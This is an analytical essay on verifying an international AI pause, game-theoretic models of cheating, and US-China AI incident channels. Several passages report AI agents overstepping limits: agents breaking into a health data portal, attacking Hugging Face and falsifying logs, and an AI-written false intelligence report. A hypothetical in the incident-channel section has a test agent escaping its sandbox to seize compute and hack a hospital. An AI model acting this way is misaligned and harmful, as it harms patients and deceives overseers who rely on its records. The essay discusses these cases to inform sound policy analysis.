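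**Chip records** can reveal what a declaration leaves out. AI chips are expensive, so there are records of factories making them, dealers selling them and owners writing them off against tax. Fithian thinks inspectors would find the vast majority of chips through these records. Experience with export controls is less encouraging. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That would be more chips than Astra needed, though of an older type and probably scattered among many buyers.

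A chip's reply time could also show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to check chips' locations. This check can detect a chip that has moved to another country, but not one that its own government is hiding at home.

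**Satellites and power data** work best for large sites. A modern AI chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them need 150 to 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines during construction, and grid records may show the load. Neither source shows whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government could also put 5,000 chips in an existing factory, where their 10 megawatts or less would be hard to notice.

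Given permission, inspectors could start now to count the chips in a data centre, read their serial numbers and compare both with the records. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In one method, which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described in 2023, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the data used in between. Inspectors then repeat some intervals, picked at random, and if the results don't match the saved copies, the chips were doing something else.

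Random checks can catch a cheat without repeating much of the work. Suppose a developer logs 10,000 intervals and uses 300 of them for a secret project. If inspectors repeat 100 at random, or 1 percent of the work, each has a 3 percent chance of being one of the 300, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching the cheat. But the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors need a reliable way to tell a harmless mismatch from a false log. They would also need to run the checks on a computer that both sides trust, because the logs contain the developer's most valuable secrets.

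**Devices on or near the chips** could reduce the need for such access. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group can answer a customer's question on its own. A device on the network cables could record this traffic, or limit it so strictly that large training runs became impractical. Security features inside the chips could keep a signed record of their use. But the device would be in the owner's building, and a state could assign its best engineers to defeat it. The device must also not reveal what the computers are working on, or rivals would refuse it for the same reason they refuse intrusive inspections.

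**Staff** can reveal projects that leave no physical trace. Thousands of people work for a frontier developer, and a secret programme would need some of the best. Inspectors could interview them in private, and a treaty could protect and reward those who report violations. Both methods work better where engineers can safely contradict the government. Amodei proposes a domestic version, with evaluators placed inside companies, and calls it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would be free to publish their findings. Infobae reports that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

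Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that evaluators have already had less access than companies promised, because even well-meaning companies want to protect their intellectual property. A Chinese inspector would meet much more resistance, and Beijing has no reason to rely on American evaluators chosen by an American company.

| Layer | Does it work now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yes | An agreed format and a duty to make them |
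| Chip records | Partly | A shared register, and a way to find smuggled chips |
| Satellite and power data | Yes, for large sites | Any view of what the chips are doing |
| Inspections | Yes, for counting chips | A confidential way to check how owners use them |
| Devices on chips | No, apart from simple location checks | Hardware that has survived attacks by a hostile state |
| Staff interviews and tips | Yes, in open societies | Protection for witnesses elsewhere |

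Two reports from 2025 reach similar conclusions about what still needs work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues assumed that states would try hard to cheat, and still found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify agreements on large-scale AI. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people. But they warned that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. A year later, Fithian told *Nautilus* that the tools were still in development and would take some time to become solid.

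Using several layers helps because a cheat has to escape all of them. Six independent layers, each with a 7 percent chance of catching a secret programme, would together have a 35 percent chance. The layers wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that bribed or threatened a data centre's staff could defeat the interviews, the inspections and the devices together.

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification recommends developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without revealing secrets. Meanwhile, it recommends setting up an incomplete system whose gaps governments can close quickly once they have the political will. The IAEA developed in this way. After its failure in Iraq, it gained the right to visit undeclared sites in countries that accepted a new protocol. An AI agency could likewise begin by collecting declarations and counting chips and add devices later, but only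 if its founding agreement allowed for them.

### Gan's agreement clock

Even good inspections have to find a violation in time for a response. Gan's model also calculates how much time there would be and how it shrinks during a pause. In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader, and both sides pause when the leader's AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning.

What the follower learns from the leader closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month, so this learning contributes a lot when the gap is wide and almost nothing when the gap is nearly closed. If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower therefore starts fast and then slows down. If its own research has a constant speed a, the gap is G and learning closes a share δ (delta) of it each month, catching up takes

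ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

In Gan's full model, which also lets research speed up, this takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

If both sides pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the time needed to close it shrinks. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips and that compute doubles every six months. Even with diminishing returns, a secret programme would do its own research twice as fast one year into the pause as on the first day, and four times as fast after two years. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months after two years. An inspection system that always took ten months to find a secret programme would therefore catch one started on the first day in time, but not one started a year later.

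The next part of the model covers whether a country gains by cheating. Each country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it advances in secret without being caught in time, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts its own programme and the two race. A country with a 32 percent chance of being caught can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as if both keep the agreement. If the chance is any higher, cheating has a lower expected score than honesty.

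More intensive monitoring costs more. If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32 percent, the level needed to deter cheating, when m × w = 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Inspectors therefore need at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months to have a 32 percent chance of finding the programme. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

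If monitoring costs half as much, inspectors need only 3.45 months and the agreement lasts until month 31.8. It ends then because Gan's pause stops after 36 months, which leaves too little time for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts anyway.

| What changes in Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
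| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

In the last row, a follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterrence would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Nuclear parity helped make SALT possible, but in Gan's model parity in compute makes a pause harder to maintain. An American negotiator could cite this as a reason to keep the chip export controls during a pause, and a Chinese negotiator would see keeping them as a demand to stay behind.

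The catch-up time in the table shrinks mainly because the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. An agreement that also stopped the production of chips for training, as Fithian and his colleagues propose, would remove most of that growth. More efficient training would still shorten the catch-up time, but more slowly.

Gan's results are less favourable to a waiting period like Amodei's. A rule that makes researchers use an older model lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent if it has no rivals. If a follower is racing, the same rule raises the total risk from 80 to 87 percent, because the leader slows down at its most dangerous stage and the follower has time to catch up. This is a reason to seek a waiting period that also binds China. It doesn't show that a national rule would do harm in practice, since the result depends on the assumption that the follower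 takes no extra care.

### How far to trust the dates

The figures of 18.9 and 31.8 months depend on numbers that Gan chose. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the lead, the catch-up time and the 75 percent risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. His model includes the financial cost of monitoring but omits the risk that monitoring might reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that risk would probably shorten the agreement. The work is a single preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, though he also checked the output himself.

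His own variations show that the dates depend heavily on his assumptions. The game assumes that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, but the scenario behind the rest of the model puts it at 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement can hold for little more than four months.

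A cheat might also gain less than the game assumes. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, overtakes the leader during the pause and still loses the race after the leader restarts. Cheating is worth the risk only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because it lets the cheat disable its rival's computers.

As long as chips accumulate and methods improve, a pause becomes easier to break every month it lasts. This trend is more reliable than the projected dates.

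Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, more than three times as long as Gan's basic example allows. Gan stops at 36 months, but his equations can be extended to cover the full five years. Over that period, halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going for only about three years. Lasting all five would require monitoring to cost about a sixth of what he assumes, because by the end a cheat would catch up in roughly 1.1 months. A delay of even one month in restarting would then leave almost no time to detect the cheating. Plan A would also pause at a more advanced level of AI, where secret research might go even faster.

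Plan A's supporters could answer that the two countries would have worked together for six years before the pause began, which might make monitoring much cheaper. The countries could also limit the growth of compute, share safety research and agree on shorter pauses that they renew after each review. A five-year pause looks very hard to sustain if the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, but the plan doesn't have to allow that growth.

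### Answering a breakout

A 1989 American assessment of the START treaty divided verification into three steps: collecting information, judging whether a violation was strategically important, and having countermeasures ready in time. The second step is easy to forget. An unregistered cluster of 50 chips might be a clerical mistake, and a government that ended the agreement over it would lose far more than it protected. Governments could agree to refer such cases to a body like SALT's Standing Consultative Commission and reserve stronger responses for violations above an agreed size.

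In Gan's model, a country responds to a breakout by restarting its own development. This requires no attack on anyone, but it works only if the honest side can restart quickly. A country that kept its chips installed, its researchers employed and its next training run prepared could respond quickly, but it could also use that readiness to break the agreement itself. Dismantling everything would reassure the rival but leave the country unable to respond. The two sides could perhaps store the equipment where both can watch it, so that neither could restart unnoticed.

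Cutting off supplies is slower but less dangerous. The members of an agreement could stop selling chips, spare parts and chipmaking machines to a state that broke it, and end its access to shared models. This would hurt a country that still depended on imports, but it would hardly affect a secret project that already had its chips and needed only a few more months.

MIRI's draft treaty goes further and lets members take "protective actions" against any state, including one that never joined, if credible evidence shows it is trying to build superintelligence. Like the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, these actions would stop that state, so members would not have to rely on a threat to race it, which would be too dangerous to carry out. But the actions could start a war between nuclear powers. The evidence would also have to convince other governments within the few months that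 remain, which is a further reason to share inspection data from the first day.

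## What rivals can agree without limiting anything

Governments that can't agree on a cap can still agree to warn each other about accidents, answer each other's questions or keep their ships apart. These confidence-building measures, which War on the Rocks (2026) describes as voluntary and non-binding, leave each side free to build whatever it likes.

Agreements that limit nothing, such as a promise to report accidents, need much less checking than arms control does. A state that secretly breaks a cap may gain a decisive lead, but one that fails to report an accident usually gains little, and its rival may mistake the accident for an attack. The main risk is that a state will call a real attack an accident.

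Confidence-building measures change what rivals expect of each other more than they change what each would gain by racing. They could therefore help in a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma they might prevent an accidental war, but both sides would still race.

### Three Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for written messages. Each had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The hotline opened ten weeks later, and operators have tested it every hour since. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell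 Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

The SALT talks produced an agreement on nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Each promised to guard its weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to announce tests of missiles that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. It is hard to say how many crises the agreement prevented, since an accident that both sides handle well attracts little attention.

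The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 has a clearer record. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. The two navies also met every year to discuss complaints. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could build, and both kept building them.

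### The American and Chinese record

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, ended without a joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published that commitment, so neither could easily deny having made it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The Straits Times credits the two summits with an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, but the specific steps came in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue,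 with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

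After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
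| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on China's AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel; both leaders will use the term "super intelligence" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" and an incident channel; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" will follow | The two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

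The difference over the name in September probably matters little, because both governments described the same two arrangements. The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. Xinhua's account of the meeting leaves out military decisions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The main evidence for the understanding is therefore what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November.

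Even Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

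An AI system could also mislead a human into approving an attack. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026 a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments define which decisions humans must make. To prevent a mistaken attack, the two sides would need rules for checking AI-generated intelligence, in addition to requiring that a person give the order.

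It is unclear whether the round of dialogue due by November took place. Bessent planned to meet He in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Washington might count that meeting, or the leaders' conversation about AI, as the promised exchange. But Xinhua's account of the summit mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel, and KJZZ's report on the summit's results mentions no testing standard, definition of an incident or opening date for the channel. The only known results on AI are the military understanding and the promise of guardrails.

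### What an incident channel would need

A government can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that no US federal law requires this, although some state laws do. The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't require them to notify regulators either. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting procedures but has no regulatory powers.

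China's government has more power over its companies, but Delo describes its oversight as split among at least four agencies. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's internal records. Officials might therefore hear about an accident quickly but not understand it.

The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's threshold would have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health data portal, while Chan's might not have. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but could give officials too many minor reports to handle. The governments could use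 both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging notices about break-ins and senior officials hearing only about serious harm.

Each side also needs a named office staffed day and night. Bessent and He can settle policy, but they can't be on call to examine server logs. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, offer a model. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

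Finally, the channel has to protect sensitive information. A victim that explains how it noticed an intruder also reveals how to avoid detection next time, and a developer that explains what its agent did may reveal an ability its rivals lack. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with weapons inspections. Officials could limit a first message to the time of the intrusion, the affected addresses and a request to stop, and the two sides could agree not to use what they learn for espionage or trade disputes. Neither could be sure the other kept that promise, so both would probably still hold back details.

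### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes from its practice network, looks for more computing power and breaks into a hospital's computer network in Chengdu. Doctors lose access to patient records, and the hospital starts turning ambulances away.

Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. An escaped AI agent and an attack by American intelligence could look the same to them. Without a channel to the US government, they might cut connections, retaliate or wait for a diplomat to find the right person in Washington, while the AI agent kept operating.

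With a working channel, the Chinese duty officer sends the times and server addresses to the American office. The American officer contacts the data centre, which identifies the customer, and that company stops the agent and saves its records. Washington then tells Beijing what happened and sends instructions for removing any software the agent left behind.

The American office might have no answer if the company didn't know what its agent had done. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI didn't work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A law requiring companies to keep records and respond to the government within hours would shorten that delay. It would work only if companies could also switch their agents off quickly.

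Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Washington could announce exactly when it would shut the agent down. If the intrusion ended then, Beijing would know that the Americans could control the agent, but not whether they had ordered the attack. Records from the company would help, though the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify logs. An outside investigation, like METR's after that attack, would be more convincing but would take weeks.

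The case becomes harder if the agent runs on an open-weight model. If someone in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer couldn't switch it off. China could only help identify the model and explain its weaknesses. It could still use the channel to deny responsibility, but Washington would have less evidence that the denial was true.

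### First steps, or a way to appear active

Supporters of such measures argue that rivals learn to cooperate on easy matters before they try difficult ones. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. The best Cold War evidence comes from Europe, where the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on its territory in the Stockholm Document of 1986, a confidence-building agreement. Fifteen months later it signed the INF Treaty, which allowed inspectors into missile bases.

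Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy by then, which may explain both agreements. Other Cold War cases don't clearly show that talking leads to limits. The superpowers didn't cap their missiles until nine years after the hotline agreement. They signed the Incidents at Sea agreement only one day before SALT I, and the same improvement in relations probably produced both.

Leaders can also use talks to look responsible while the race continues. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the day after the summit Bessent told CNBC that American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but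 that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks.

The critics are right that these talks are weak evidence that rivals are willing to slow down. But a channel that stopped a hospital accident from turning into a conflict would be worthwhile even if the rivals never agreed to any limit. The channel would be harmful if leaders cited it as a reason not to regulate AI at home, or if it made them feel safe enough to race faster.

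How soon the channel opens will be an early sign of which view is right. The hotline took ten weeks, and at that pace the AI channel would open by about 5 December 2026. Regular test messages and named duty officers would show that the two governments intend to use it. If the leaders announce the same channel again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, without naming an office or an opening date, the critics' view will look stronger.

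A warning that embarrasses the country sending it would be better evidence of cooperation than any announcement. So would a channel that stayed open during a dispute, since China has broken off contact before. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and in July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

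Supporters' strongest evidence would be the two sides starting to exchange information that a limit would require, such as test results for dangerous abilities or lists of large data centres. A government that only wanted to avoid accidents would have little reason to declare its data centres. One considering a cap would need to know whether its rival's declarations were accurate, and could start checking them before either side promised to limit anything.
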